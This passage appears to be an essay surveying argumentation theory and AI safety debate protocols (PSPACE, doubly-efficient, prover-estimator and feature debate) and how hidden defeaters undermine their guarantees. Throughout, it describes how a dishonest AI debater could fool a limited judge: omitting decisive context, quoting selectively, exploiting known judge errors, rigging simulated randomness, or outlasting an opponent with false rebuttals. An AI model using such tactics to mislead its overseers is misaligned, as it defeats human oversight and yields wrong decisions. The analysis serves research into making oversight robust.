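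Adding the counterargument may still not settle whether the bridge is safe. "It passed, so it is safe" and "it has the weld, so it is unsafe" contradict each other, so each attacks the other and both end up undecided. ASPIC+ can break the tie by ranking the rules, so that a rebuttal fails if it is strictly weaker than the argument it targets. The version that Odekerken and colleagues study compares only the last rule on each side. A highways authority might rank the weld rule above the inspection rule because the weld rule covers a narrower class of bridges. An isolated judge would need to know that ranking as well as both arguments.

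### When further information can no longer matter

Since a judge often can't see everything, it would help to know when the missing information makes no difference. *Status stability* is the property that no information still obtainable could change whether a claim is accepted. (Prover-estimator debate, a protocol that works with probabilities, uses the word "stability" for a different property, which concerns probability estimates.)

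The simplest way to study this is with an incomplete framework, which marks some arguments or attacks as uncertain. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* describes completing such a framework by deciding whether each uncertain item is present or absent. The resulting completion is an ordinary framework, whose arguments are labelled in the usual way. An argument's status is stable if it is the same in every completion.

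If A is certain and B, C and D are uncertain, there are eight completions. A is in for five of them and out for three, so its status is not stable. A judge who can ask questions should begin with B. If the first gauge is not faulty, A is in regardless of C and D, and the judge can stop. If it is faulty, the judge should ask about D next, because a bad batch leaves A out whether or not the second gauge agreed. The judge needs to ask about C only if the first gauge is faulty and there was no bad batch.

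Treating every combination of arguments as possible can make a claim look less stable than it is. Suppose a sensor log might contain an entry about an alarm, and that any such entry also records that technicians were testing the alarm. The entry would supply both an objection to A and an answer to that objection. If the two arguments are marked as uncertain separately, one of the four completions contains the objection without the answer, and A is out. But the two arguments can only appear together or not at all, and A is in either way. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that ASPIC+ with uncertain premises or rules can generate sets of completions that no framework with independently uncertain arguments can. Adding dependencies such as "if this argument is present, so is that one" removes this limitation. When a judge reads only selected quotes, a debater can create the impossible completion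 by quoting the part of the log entry about the alarm and omitting the part about the test.

Odekerken and colleagues avoid the problem by making facts uncertain instead of arguments. They start from a list of *queryables*, the facts that somebody might still establish, together with their negations. Adding any consistent selection of these to the knowledge base gives a possible future state of the case, and a claim's status is stable if it is the same in all of them. Their example comes from the investigation of suspicious web shops. An investigator knows that a shop's address resembles that of a popular shop, and has four defeasible rules:

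- A similar address suggests typosquatting, the use of a misspelling of another shop's address.
- Typosquatting suggests deception.
- Unrealistically low prices suggest deception.
- Registration with a trustmark company suggests that there is no deception.

The claim of deception is defended when the address is the only evidence. But three things are still unknown: whether the address is a misspelling, whether the prices are too low, and whether the shop is registered. Each could turn out true, turn out false or stay unknown, which gives 27 possible future states. If all the rules are equally strong, the claim is defended in 14 of them, blocked in 7 and out in 6.

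A fact is *relevant* if it belongs to a minimal set of additions that would make the status stable. To make the claim of deception permanently defended, the investigator must learn that the shop is not registered and either that the address is a misspelling or that the prices are too low. Those three facts are relevant to that goal, but the fact that the prices are normal is not. The Netherlands Police use the same idea in a fraud complaint intake system to decide when the system has asked enough questions.

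An investigation can reach stability without reaching an answer. If the address is a misspelling and the shop is also registered, the claim of deception is blocked in every possible future state. Further questions are then pointless, but the investigator still doesn't know whether the shop is deceiving anyone.

### Why stability is hard to prove

Odekerken and colleagues study a version of ASPIC+ in which rules are defeasible, premises are certain, and the only attacks are rebuttals. They prove that computing a claim's current status takes polynomial time. Deciding whether the status is stable is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a fact is relevant is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

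For a debate, the most useful consequence of these results is that instability has short proofs. Suppose Alice claims that the bridge's status is stable and Bob disagrees. Bob can prove his point with one defeating completion, which is a list of queryable facts that would change the status if they were added. The list is short, and the judge can check it quickly by computing the status with those facts in place.

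Alice generally has no equivalent move. She has to show that no combination of facts would change the status, and with 20 open yes-or-no questions there are 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. Some cases have shortcuts, such as when observation has already confirmed the conclusion of every rule in her argument and no possible fact supports the opposite conclusion. She can then point this out. But because the problem is coNP-complete, no method gives short, quickly checkable proofs in every case unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A judge may have to settle for the weaker evidence that Bob looked for a defeating combination and did not produce one.

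Relevance is harder because it combines the two kinds of question. To prove that a fact is relevant, Bob must describe a possible state of the case in which the status is not yet stable but would become stable if the fact were added. He can prove that the status is not yet stable with a single example, but proving that the fact would make it stable raises the same difficulty Alice had. A judge faces this problem when deciding which documents to request, which is formally harder than deciding whether to request any.

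These are worst-case results, and real cases can be much easier. Odekerken and colleagues wrote exact algorithms for both problems and found that they ran fast enough on real police data to be used while a citizen is online. An earlier approximate algorithm for stability missed some stable claims but never labeled an unstable claim stable. Those errors lead to extra questions but never end an inquiry too soon, which is what a cautious judge would want. But the police rules cover a narrow field, and the experiments do not show that the same speed is possible for a debate about an AI system's research plan.

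The difficulty also depends on what the debaters commit to. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, ask whether a whole set of arguments keeps its status in every completion, for example whether it remains admissible. For admissible sets, checking stability and relevance then takes only polynomial time. If Alice had to commit to {A, C} as her complete defence, a judge could quickly find out that D would make that set inadmissible. But this test is stricter than asking about A alone. If D turns up, {A, C} is no longer admissible even if another reply to B still protects A, so Alice could lose the point while being right about A. Xiong and Zhang report difficulty finding a fast test for relevance under grounded semantics.

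### Everything that might be learned must be on the list

All these results assume that someone has listed in advance everything that might be learned. In the work of Odekerken and colleagues, new information can include facts from the list of queryables, but not other facts or new rules. This assumption suits a fraud complaint, where the investigators know which questions they can ask, better than it suits reasoning about a bridge, where it may be impossible to list everything relevant in advance.

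Suppose the list covers both gauges but not the batch they came from. Once the judge knows that the first gauge was faulty and that the second agreed with it, the algorithm correctly reports that A is in and its status is stable. If the manufacturer's announcement arrives the next day, A is out. The proof of stability was valid for the list, but the list did not include D.

Lengthening the list only adds possible futures, so it can make a stable status unstable but never the reverse. As long as the rules stay the same, Bob's proof of instability remains valid whatever is added, while Alice's proof of stability holds only for the list she used. A finding of stability should prompt a judge to ask who wrote the list and how.

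Adding a catch-all entry such as "some unlisted fault exists" does not solve the problem. The entry would be an uncertain argument that attacks A and that nothing attacks, so there would always be a completion in which A is out. Adding a similar entry for every defeasible step would make every accepted defeasible conclusion unstable. That may be an accurate description of such conclusions, but the judge could not use it to identify which ones need more investigation. Status stability is useful only if somebody decides that certain possibilities are not worth considering, and that decision is itself defeasible.

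### Lara: checking support without accepting the claim

He and Liu designed the language Lara for research claims that machines write and other machines check. Lara separates whether an argument is well formed from whether its claim stands. A mathematical proof establishes both at once, because deduction is monotonic. In Lara, a checked argument only becomes a node in an argumentation framework, and the framework's grounded labelling then determines the claim's status.

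The running example is a report that a new method beats an older one, scoring 0.74 against 0.71. The checker certifies the deduction that 0.71 is less than 0.74. The conclusion that the method improves accuracy is defeasible, and the rule that supports it comes with mandatory questions about whether the assignment was random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect also appears on other data. In the first version of the file, nobody has answered the last question. The checker would reject a file containing the incomplete argument, so the authors leave it out, and the claim receives the status "gap", meaning that it has no complete argument.

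The second version adds evidence that answers the question, which completes the argument. But it also cites a failed experiment in which the improvement vanished when the data changed. This undercuts the rule, so the claim is "defeated". The arithmetic is justified in both versions, so a judge who checked only the comparison of scores would have been right both times but would have learned very little about whether the method works.

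Mandatory questions require an author to address some exceptions before the argument counts. This is more demanding than trusting an opponent to raise them, but it covers only the questions that the rule-writers thought of. The failed experiment was already recorded in the file for the first version, where it had no effect. A recorded fact does not defeat anything until somebody declares it as an attack, so a defeater can be on file but missing from the graph that determines the verdict.

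He and Liu checked most of their theory in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and tested their software on 673 inputs that should produce verdicts and 66 malformed ones. This is good evidence that the checker computes statuses as intended, but it doesn't show how often authors declare the objections they know of. The checker also doesn't verify that the recorded measurements are accurate.

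One of their machine-checked examples resembles the isolated judge's situation. An argument moves from one file to another and remains well formed, but the second file contains an extra attacker, so its claim goes from justified to defeated. Lara's test guarantees that the status carries over only if the arguments in the two files match one for one and the attacks match in both directions, so comparing the supporting argument alone is not enough.

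Lara also has a rule for files from which someone has removed suspect evidence. Removing evidence may delete an attack and so raise the status of a claim that should have been defeated. The checker therefore traces the arrows forward from everything the removal affected and reports any claim whose support it reaches as "evidence-blocked". He and Liu prove that any claim the checker still reports as justified would also be justified with the removed material restored. A debate protocol that withholds arguments from its judges could use the same rule and treat every claim downstream of those arguments as unsettled, but the rule would cover only arguments that somebody had already put on file.

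## What formal models of debate assume about a single step

Argumentation theory specifies what a judge should accept given the arguments presented, but not which arguments two competing debaters will present. Formal models of debate, which come mostly from complexity theory and game theory, are meant to fill this gap, and several include proofs that the right answer wins. These proofs depend on assumptions about what the judge sees or decides correctly at a single step, and a hidden defeater can make those assumptions false.

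### Optimal play and the final check

To find out how powerful debate could be in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. H reads the question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. The range of questions it can settle grows with the number of statements:

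- With no statements, H(q) settles only what H could work out alone. This is the class P.
- With one statement from Alice, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), that is, if some statement x makes H output yes. This is the class NP, where every yes answer has a short proof.
- With a reply from Bob, the answer is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply.

Each further statement adds a quantifier. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form for a suitable H. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

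If the formula is true, Alice can always choose a statement that keeps the rest of it true, whatever Bob replies, so H outputs yes in the end. If it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false. The debater with the right answer therefore wins under optimal play.

This argument works backwards from H's last output, which is correct by definition. If the judge sometimes errs, the judge's outputs define a different formula, and optimal play gives the answer to that formula. In the prime-counting debate, a single error is enough to change the result. Suppose the judge's test is right about every number up to a billion except 91 (7 × 13), which it classifies as prime. Alice overstates the count by one. Each time she splits a range, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob has to dispute that half, because her figure for the other half is correct. The debate narrows to 91, the judge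 calls it prime, and Alice wins. If Alice had given the true count, Bob could have won by disputing the half that contains 91 at each split.

The judge's high average accuracy does not help, because a debater who knows about the error can choose which number the judge tests. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by Abram Demski, points out that the PSPACE argument assumes a perfect judge who is limited only in resources and can identify the problems in an argument given enough information.

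An isolated judge may lack that information. Whether 91 is prime depends only on 91, so a judge can get it wrong only by miscalculating. Every question in the PSPACE model is like this, since q alone determines the right answer. But the premises about the bridge don't settle the answer, so a judge who reasons from them correctly can still give the wrong final verdict.

Irving and colleagues also consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The PSPACE result still holds, provided that the statements have polynomial size. In Go, for example, a judge can check each move without remembering the whole game because the board position records what the next move depends on. A comparable statement about the bridge would have to carry forward every fact that might defeat a later step.

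Irving and colleagues are less sure about human judges. They imagine a judge who knows no category theory ruling on an inference about "free functors" in a long proof. If both debaters accept the premises, the judge can check the inference by its form alone. But Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks equally logical but has a hidden flaw.

They also identify a case where no single step looks wrong but the result is misleading. Suppose Alice simulates a year of wind loads on the bridge. Each hour's gusts are supposed to be random, but she gets to pick them, so she can make every hour calm. A year without a storm is implausible, but if the debate halves the year until one hour is left, the judge will see only a plausible calm hour and find nothing wrong with it. Bob might be able to expose the trick with a statistic for the whole year, but Irving and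 colleagues doubt that such a statistic exists in general.

### Weak factored cognition

Commenting on Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah sets out what debate requires of a human judge. He calls the condition the weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis. For every question with a correct answer, there must be a tree of subquestions and answers that supports it, such that:

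- at every leaf, a human can verify that the answer is correct
- at every other node, a human can verify that the answer is correct, assuming that the answers to its subquestions are correct
- the human never verifies an incorrect answer when the subanswers are correct

(In the strong version, the human must also be able to find the tree. Debate leaves that to the debaters and assumes they are capable enough.)

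The first two conditions allow an honest debater to defend a correct answer, and the last prevents a dishonest one from defending a wrong answer. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong. The judge would reject it if all her subanswers were correct, so she needs at least one wrong subanswer to win. Bob challenges that one. Alice must then defend it with further subanswers, and at least one of those must also be wrong. The debate eventually reaches a leaf with a wrong answer, which the judge rejects.

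This argument fails immediately for the cracked bridge. Alice's answer that the bridge is safe is wrong. Her two subanswers, about the pass in May and about bridges that pass, are both correct, so Bob has no wrong subanswer to challenge. A judge who sees nothing else and accepts her conclusion has verified an incorrect answer given correct subanswers, which the last condition forbids.

The other two conditions can still hold. The correct answer has a good tree, in which the alarm went off, this alarm means a crack, and cracked bridges are unsafe. But that tree does not help if the protocol examines only Alice's tree.

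A judge who rejected all defeasible steps would satisfy the last condition but fail the second. If another bridge has the same inspection record but no crack, Alice's answer is correct for that bridge, and the judge sees the same two premises. Any rule for judging the step from those premises alone must give the same verdict on both bridges, so it will be wrong about one of them. To do better, the judge needs a subanswer that is correct for one bridge and incorrect for the other.

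Shah describes one that would work. The tree could contain the question "What is the best defeater?" with the answer "None". That answer is correct for the sound bridge and incorrect for the cracked one, where Bob can refute it by naming the crack. But the judge cannot verify "None" and has to trust that the debaters have searched all the counterarguments and found nothing better. Shah notes that weak factored cognition doesn't normally allow this assumption.

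### The human-judgement oracle in doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. Its model separates human judgement from computation, which makes it easier to see what the guarantee covers.

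The debaters carry out a plan, which can be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Formally, the plan is an algorithm M. Whenever it calls for judgement, M sends a query to an oracle O, a black box that returns one bit. The oracle stands for human judgement and for other outside feedback such as search results and sensor readings. In the basic protocol, which allows cross-examination of separate copies of the debaters:

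1. Alice writes out all T steps of the plan's execution.
2. Bob names one step t that he says is wrong, and the entries I(t) that M reads when it carries out that step.
3. The verifier reads only those entries, carries out step t, and consults O if the step requires it. Alice wins if her result for the step matches.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong given the entries it reads. Bob can find such a step by running the plan himself. If her whole record is right, any step he names will pass the check. The verifier makes a constant number of queries to O, however long the record is.

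Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Under the plan, Alice searches the literature, excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combines their results statistically. O decides whether a study is clearly flawed.

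In the version with human raters, Alice predicts how likely a rater is to agree with her. For example, she might exclude a study and predict a 75% chance that a rater would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this prediction, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

Suppose Alice includes a different study and predicts that 10 per cent of raters will call it flawed. The text she supplies describes a proper randomised trial. The plan did not tell her to include the appendix, which records that most of the control group drank coffee every day. Bob has read the appendix and objects. The raters see only Alice's text, and about 10 per cent of them call the study flawed. Alice wins, and the bad study stays in the review.

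This outcome is consistent with the theorem, which defines the correct answer as the output of M when O answers its queries. O's replies therefore count as correct by definition. If a query leaves out important context and O gives a mistaken reply, an honest debater should predict that mistaken reply. The theorem guarantees that the answer agrees with the oracle, but whether the answer is also true of caffeine depends on the plan and on what the raters see.

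A better plan could bring the two closer together by requiring every query to contain the full study, its appendices and any later corrections. The number of queries would stay constant, and the verifier's time would grow in proportion to the length of each query. The theorem allows as much context as the designer is willing to give the verifier time to read, but it does not specify how much is enough. The same question applies to the paper's opening example, in which human raters see only a small, fixed number of sentences from a long contract. A definition on another page can change what those sentences mean.

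Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their results apply to computations that a human could have verified by reading the entire transcript. But their model represents this reader as an algorithm, M, that sends separate queries to O. A person reading the whole transcript might notice that "the iceberg" changes meaning between two steps of an argument. M would detect the change only if its instructions included comparing those steps.

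The result also extends to an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities, which is closer to how groups of raters behave. For each random step, Alice states a probability, and the two debaters generate the random number together. Neither can control it if the other is honest, so Alice can no longer choose a year of calm weather in the wind simulation.

This version requires the plan to be insensitive to small changes in the oracle. If the probability of each reply changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ, where K is a constant that measures the plan's sensitivity. A hidden defeater can change the probability of a reply by much more. If telling the raters about the appendix would change a firm yes to a firm no, δ is 1, and for any K of 1 or more the bound allows any change in the probability of the final answer.

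The theorem for this version guarantees that Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is right. When it is wrong and her opponent plays honestly, she wins with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap, but it only averages out chance, and the raters will lack the appendix every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some queries incorrectly. They suggest studying errors on an arbitrary set of queries of limited size and errors on a random set. Hidden defeaters seem closer to the arbitrary kind, which is harder to handle, because a dishonest debater can search for the queries where they occur.

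### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. Recursive debate doesn't, but it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, human judgement determines how far off Bob's estimate was.

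Alice also earns a reward in earlier rounds if Bob's estimate for a claim is inconsistent with his estimates for its subclaims and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. If her argument contains a flaw that even she cannot find, Bob can spread a little doubt across all the subclaims. Alice then can't tell which estimate is badly wrong, so she earns little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

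- Completeness: a prover who gives correct answers and can split the problem in a stable way has a guaranteed positive expected payoff against any estimator.
- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator, using comparable computing power, who limits the prover's average payoff according to how often her answers are correct.

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims have only small effects on its conclusion. Formally, if the answer on each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ = q. The definition of stability in an earlier version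 of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrected. Soundness does not require stability, so the protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, including some correct ones.

These results concern the resources needed to resist a flaw that neither debater can locate, and they do not solve the problem of hidden defeaters. The model uses a fixed rule to compute the answer to each claim from the answers to its subclaims. It defines the correct answer as whatever the rule gives when the subanswers are correct, so Shah's last condition holds by definition. Stability limits the effect of errors in the listed subclaims, but not the effect of a fact missing from the list.

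Suppose the rule gives "safe" whenever a bridge passed and bridges that pass are normally safe. Bob knows about the crack, so he puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 0.05. When Alice presents her two subclaims, he honestly gives each a probability close to 1. The rule then almost always gives "safe". If Alice said that Bob's first estimate was too low, she earns a reward proportional to the gap of about 0.95. Bob loses points because he used a fact that the subclaims leave out. If he lowers his estimate for one subclaim to seem consistent, Alice can keep debating that subclaim until human judgement shows that he was wrong.

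Bob, the estimator, also can't explain himself, because he can only give a number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the argument-and-counterargument structure of the 2018 game. Their example of ordinary recursive debate shows why this matters. One debater defends a piece of code by citing a library's documentation, and the other replies that the production system runs a different version. The documentation was a good reason to trust the code, but the version difference is a defeater, and a judge can easily check it once the second debater has mentioned it.

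Adding the subclaim "nothing is abnormal" would let Bob express his doubt without naming the crack. He could assign the subclaim a probability of 0.05, and Alice would have to show that this was too low. But as with circumscription, a judge ruling on that subclaim in the last round needs the wider context. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protection against systematic errors in human judgement to future work.

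### Feature debate and the facts nobody reveals

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) includes the missing information in its model, called "feature debate". A world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and a question asks for the value of some function f of these features. Both debaters know the whole world. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

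The model leaves out lies about features, on the grounds that the judge could check and punish them. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each feature. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The estimate can be wrong only because some features were never revealed.

Parity questions are among the hardest in this model. Suppose a staircase lamp has three switches and is lit when an odd number of them are up. All three are up, so the lamp is lit. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen only two of them still thinks the lamp has a 50 per cent chance of being lit, because the third switch could make it either.

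Suppose each debater can reveal two features. Alice can show two of the three switches, while Bob can use his turns on irrelevant facts such as the colour of the carpet. Their four statements could reveal all three switches, but only if Bob helps. Both debaters' best strategy is to answer ½, which is wrong by ½ whether the lamp is lit or not.

The judge can be confidently wrong if the switches are usually down. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being up, independently of the others:

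| Switches the judge has seen (all up) | Judge's probability that the lamp is lit |
|---|---|
| none | 14% |
| one | 90% |
| two | 5% |
| all three | 100% |

After seeing two of the three relevant facts, the judge is 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer. Much as in the chain of arguments about the gauges, that confidence does not indicate whether the next fact will reverse the judge's conclusion.

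Suppose Alice says the lamp is lit, Bob says it is dark, and each makes two statements. If Bob speaks last, he wins. When Alice begins by revealing one switch, Bob mentions the carpet, which is irrelevant. If Alice then reveals a second switch, the judge's probability that the lamp is lit falls to 5 per cent, and Bob does nothing to change it. If she doesn't, Bob reveals the second switch. Opening with an irrelevant fact doesn't help Alice, because Bob can then reveal the first switch and leave her in the same position. If Alice speaks last instead, she can ensure that the judge's probability ends at 90 per cent or higher. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order of speaking as a simple test, since a large difference would mean that the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

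They also describe questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which resemble the faulty gauge and the second gauge. At first, neither affects the judge's estimate. When Bob reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the fix. With enough such problems, Bob can use up all her turns. If a fix consists of several features, Alice needs several statements to answer each of Bob's. She can then lose even though her answer is correct and Bob has said only true things.

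Kovařík and Carey prove that debate reaches the true answer when each debater can reveal as many features as the answer depends on, because either debater can then show all of them. With three statements each, Alice could settle the question about the lamp. If the answer depends on even one more feature than each debater can reveal, the worst-case error can be as large as possible.

Shorter debates can also do well when the features are independent evidence, which means that they are statistically independent once the true answer is fixed. Each feature then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has seen:

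final log-odds = prior log-odds + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

Each debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest evidence for their own side, and the order of speaking no longer matters. The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the two sides' unrevealed evidence. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first and the judge knows how many features are relevant, the judge can also calculate a limit on the effect of the unrevealed features without knowing what they are.

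Undercutting defeaters break the independence condition, because the weight the judge should give the pass in May depends on whether the gauge was faulty. A rebutting defeater such as the crack can fit the condition better, but it may be so strong that omitting it causes a very large error.

A further result applies when the importance of features falls off quickly. Suppose feature i accounts for at most 1/2ⁱ of the possible variation in the answer, and the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. If the answer can vary by at most L and each debater makes N statements, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 16 statements each, the error is at most L/16. To rely on this bound, a judge needs to know in advance which features matter most and that no feature low on the list can overturn the answer. For example, a single crack can make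 a bridge unsafe even if the rest of its record is excellent.

Kovařík and Carey's judge also updates on each feature as if the debaters had not selected it strategically. A judge who accounted for this strategy might notice that Bob revealed two switches and then stopped, and ask about the third.

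## Whether an opponent will reveal the defeater

The usual reply to the problem of hidden defeaters is that the judge can rely on Bob to mention the crack in the bridge, because Bob knows about it and loses if Alice wins by leaving it out. Economists make the same point about lobbying and trials. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, argue that when speakers have conflicting preferences over a decision, one of them always has an incentive to correct the decision maker's mistaken inference.

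Bob also has to be able to act on that incentive. For the reply to succeed in a particular debate, all of the following must be true:

- A defeater exists, and someone could state it briefly enough to fit into the debate.
- Bob finds it.
- The rules let him raise it at the step the judge is ruling on.
- The judge recognises that it defeats the step.
- The exchange ends before Alice gets the last word with a false counter-defeater that the judge believes.

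Bob knows about the crack and could easily describe it. But he can't raise it if the rules make him dispute one of Alice's premises, and raising it won't help if the judge doesn't know what the sensor measures. Even if the judge understands, Alice can reply that this sensor gives false alarms in cold weather. If her reply is false but the judge believes it and the debate stops there, the bridge opens just as if Bob had said nothing. In other cases, the opponent may not know about the defeater at all. Nobody can report a flaw inside a weld that no instrument has reached, and a short quotation may omit the context that overturns a claim about a film.

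Loosening the rules to help Bob can also help a dishonest debater. In discussing his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski imagines a debate about 2 + 2. The first player says the answer is 4, because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The second says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 5 is one less than 6. When the first player asks which step in the argument for 4 is wrong, the second replies that the mistake could be anywhere in a huge argument, and asks which step in the argument for 5 is wrong. The wrong step is 2 + 3 = 6, but the second player can keep defending it in the same way (2 + 4 is 7, and 6 is one less than 7) until the debate ends.

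Bob needs the right to object without disputing a premise, but the second player uses the same right to avoid examining a correct argument. Shah suggests making the debate explore both players' arguments in parallel, which doubles the work but removes the advantage of steering the debate. A judge with a limited number of rounds may still use them all before reaching the end of the false argument.

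### Demski's scoring rule

In his essay, Demski tries to build a case for debate on the opponent's ability to expose bad arguments. He begins with Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome badly violates a person's values, someone could explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls this explanation a defeater, using the word more broadly than Pollock does. He then assumes that bad arguments, including bad defeaters, also have defeaters.

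He needs this second assumption because an AI system trained simply to attack proposals could learn to talk a person out of almost anything, so its objections would not be reliable. But if every false objection has a true answer, a second system can supply that answer, a third can challenge any false objection to it, and so on. Demski doesn't think the original hypothesis is clearly true or false, but he thinks it makes some sense, because it is hard to say what violating people's values would mean if nobody could explain the violation to them. He supports the second assumption similarly, by asking what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way nobody could describe.

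Demski assumes that the judge is easy to fool but will correct a mistake once someone explains it. Such a judge, checking delivery routes recommended by an AI system, might approve any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without measuring it, until someone explains the mistake. In the bridge example, the judge will appreciate the importance of the crack if Bob explains it well enough.

One player opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new contribution, assuming that nothing will defeat it. A player who seems to refute the previous argument gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing for that turn. The debate stops at random or when neither player has more to say.

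In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a building that bans pets, and convinces the judge that bringing donuts to work would be better. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This reply also convinces the judge, and the second AI concedes. Each player has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

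To see when a refutation is worth making, suppose the judge will accept it, and let r be the probability that the other player then refutes it successfully. If the debate doesn't stop early, and leaving aside any later turns, the expected score is

1 − 2r,

which is positive only when r is below one half. More generally, a player should be more than twice as likely to convince the judge as to suffer a successful refutation in return. This is supposed to favour honesty because a lie is likely to meet a true refutation, whereas a true objection can be refuted only by another lie.

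A penalty of 1 point would not be enough to deter lying. Suppose the debate stops after a given turn with probability p, and the opponent always refutes the lie if it continues. The lie then has an expected score of 1 − (1 − p), or p, which is above zero. With a penalty of 2 points, the expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is below zero only if the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. If the chance of stopping is 10 per cent, the lie is worth +0.1 points under the first penalty and −0.8 under the second.

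The scores accumulate, so a player who has already told one lie gains nothing by telling another to protect it. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, where the judge picks one winner at the end, a losing player risks nothing by continuing to lie.

But the same penalty can keep Bob from mentioning the crack. Suppose Alice has a 60 per cent chance of persuading the judge that the alarm was false. If Bob mentions the crack, his expected score is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so he does better by conceding. In a zero-sum debate he would mention it, because a 40 per cent chance of winning is better than none. Demski's scoring therefore discourages lies but risks hiding true defeaters in the cases where a false reply would be most persuasive.

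Demski quotes a warning about rules of this general kind from Vojtěch Kovařík, one of the two researchers behind feature debate. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but will say nothing if it means that both sides lose. Demski accepts that this criticism applies to his game when the players aren't already honest. He compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and both do better if neither attacks.

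### Who gets the last word

Shah asked why the payoffs couldn't be zero-sum. Demski answered that false defeaters might never run out. The losing player could keep producing them, the judge would change sides after each one, and the winner would be whoever spoke last. A player who was otherwise certain to lose would take that chance. The labels in a chain of attacks also flip with each new argument when all the arguments are true, but here half of them are false.

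Shah replied that a player can keep arguing and still lose. If every line of dispute reaches, before time runs out, a true claim that no false defeater can convincingly answer, the honest player always has the last word. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone, even with zero-sum payoffs. Demski agreed that this follows if honest arguments eventually win.

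Shah's cautious guess was that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing objection to any claim, true or false. He argued that in this worst case no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because the players can observe only that every statement has a successful answer, which doesn't separate true statements from false ones. He expected play to settle into either the first player making a statement and the second conceding, or the two refuting each other until one happens to get the last word.

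Demski conceded the point and also accepted Shah's objection that Demski's scoring would let the first player lie while the second kept quiet for fear of a dishonest refutation. He added a note to the essay saying that he had not given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum payoffs, and that if a dishonest player can argue forever, debate has bigger problems than its scoring.

Shah backed away from a different claim, that Demski's assumptions imply the weak version of factored cognition. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato had fish and no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the correct answer, but no tree of arguments supports it. Shah agreed that debate would not produce that answer. He thought an AI system should answer that nobody can tell, or perhaps guess based on the typical Greek diet. If an opponent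 disputes that answer and fails to give a better one, the failure is evidence that no better answer is available. That evidence is good only if the opponent would have found a better answer had there been one.

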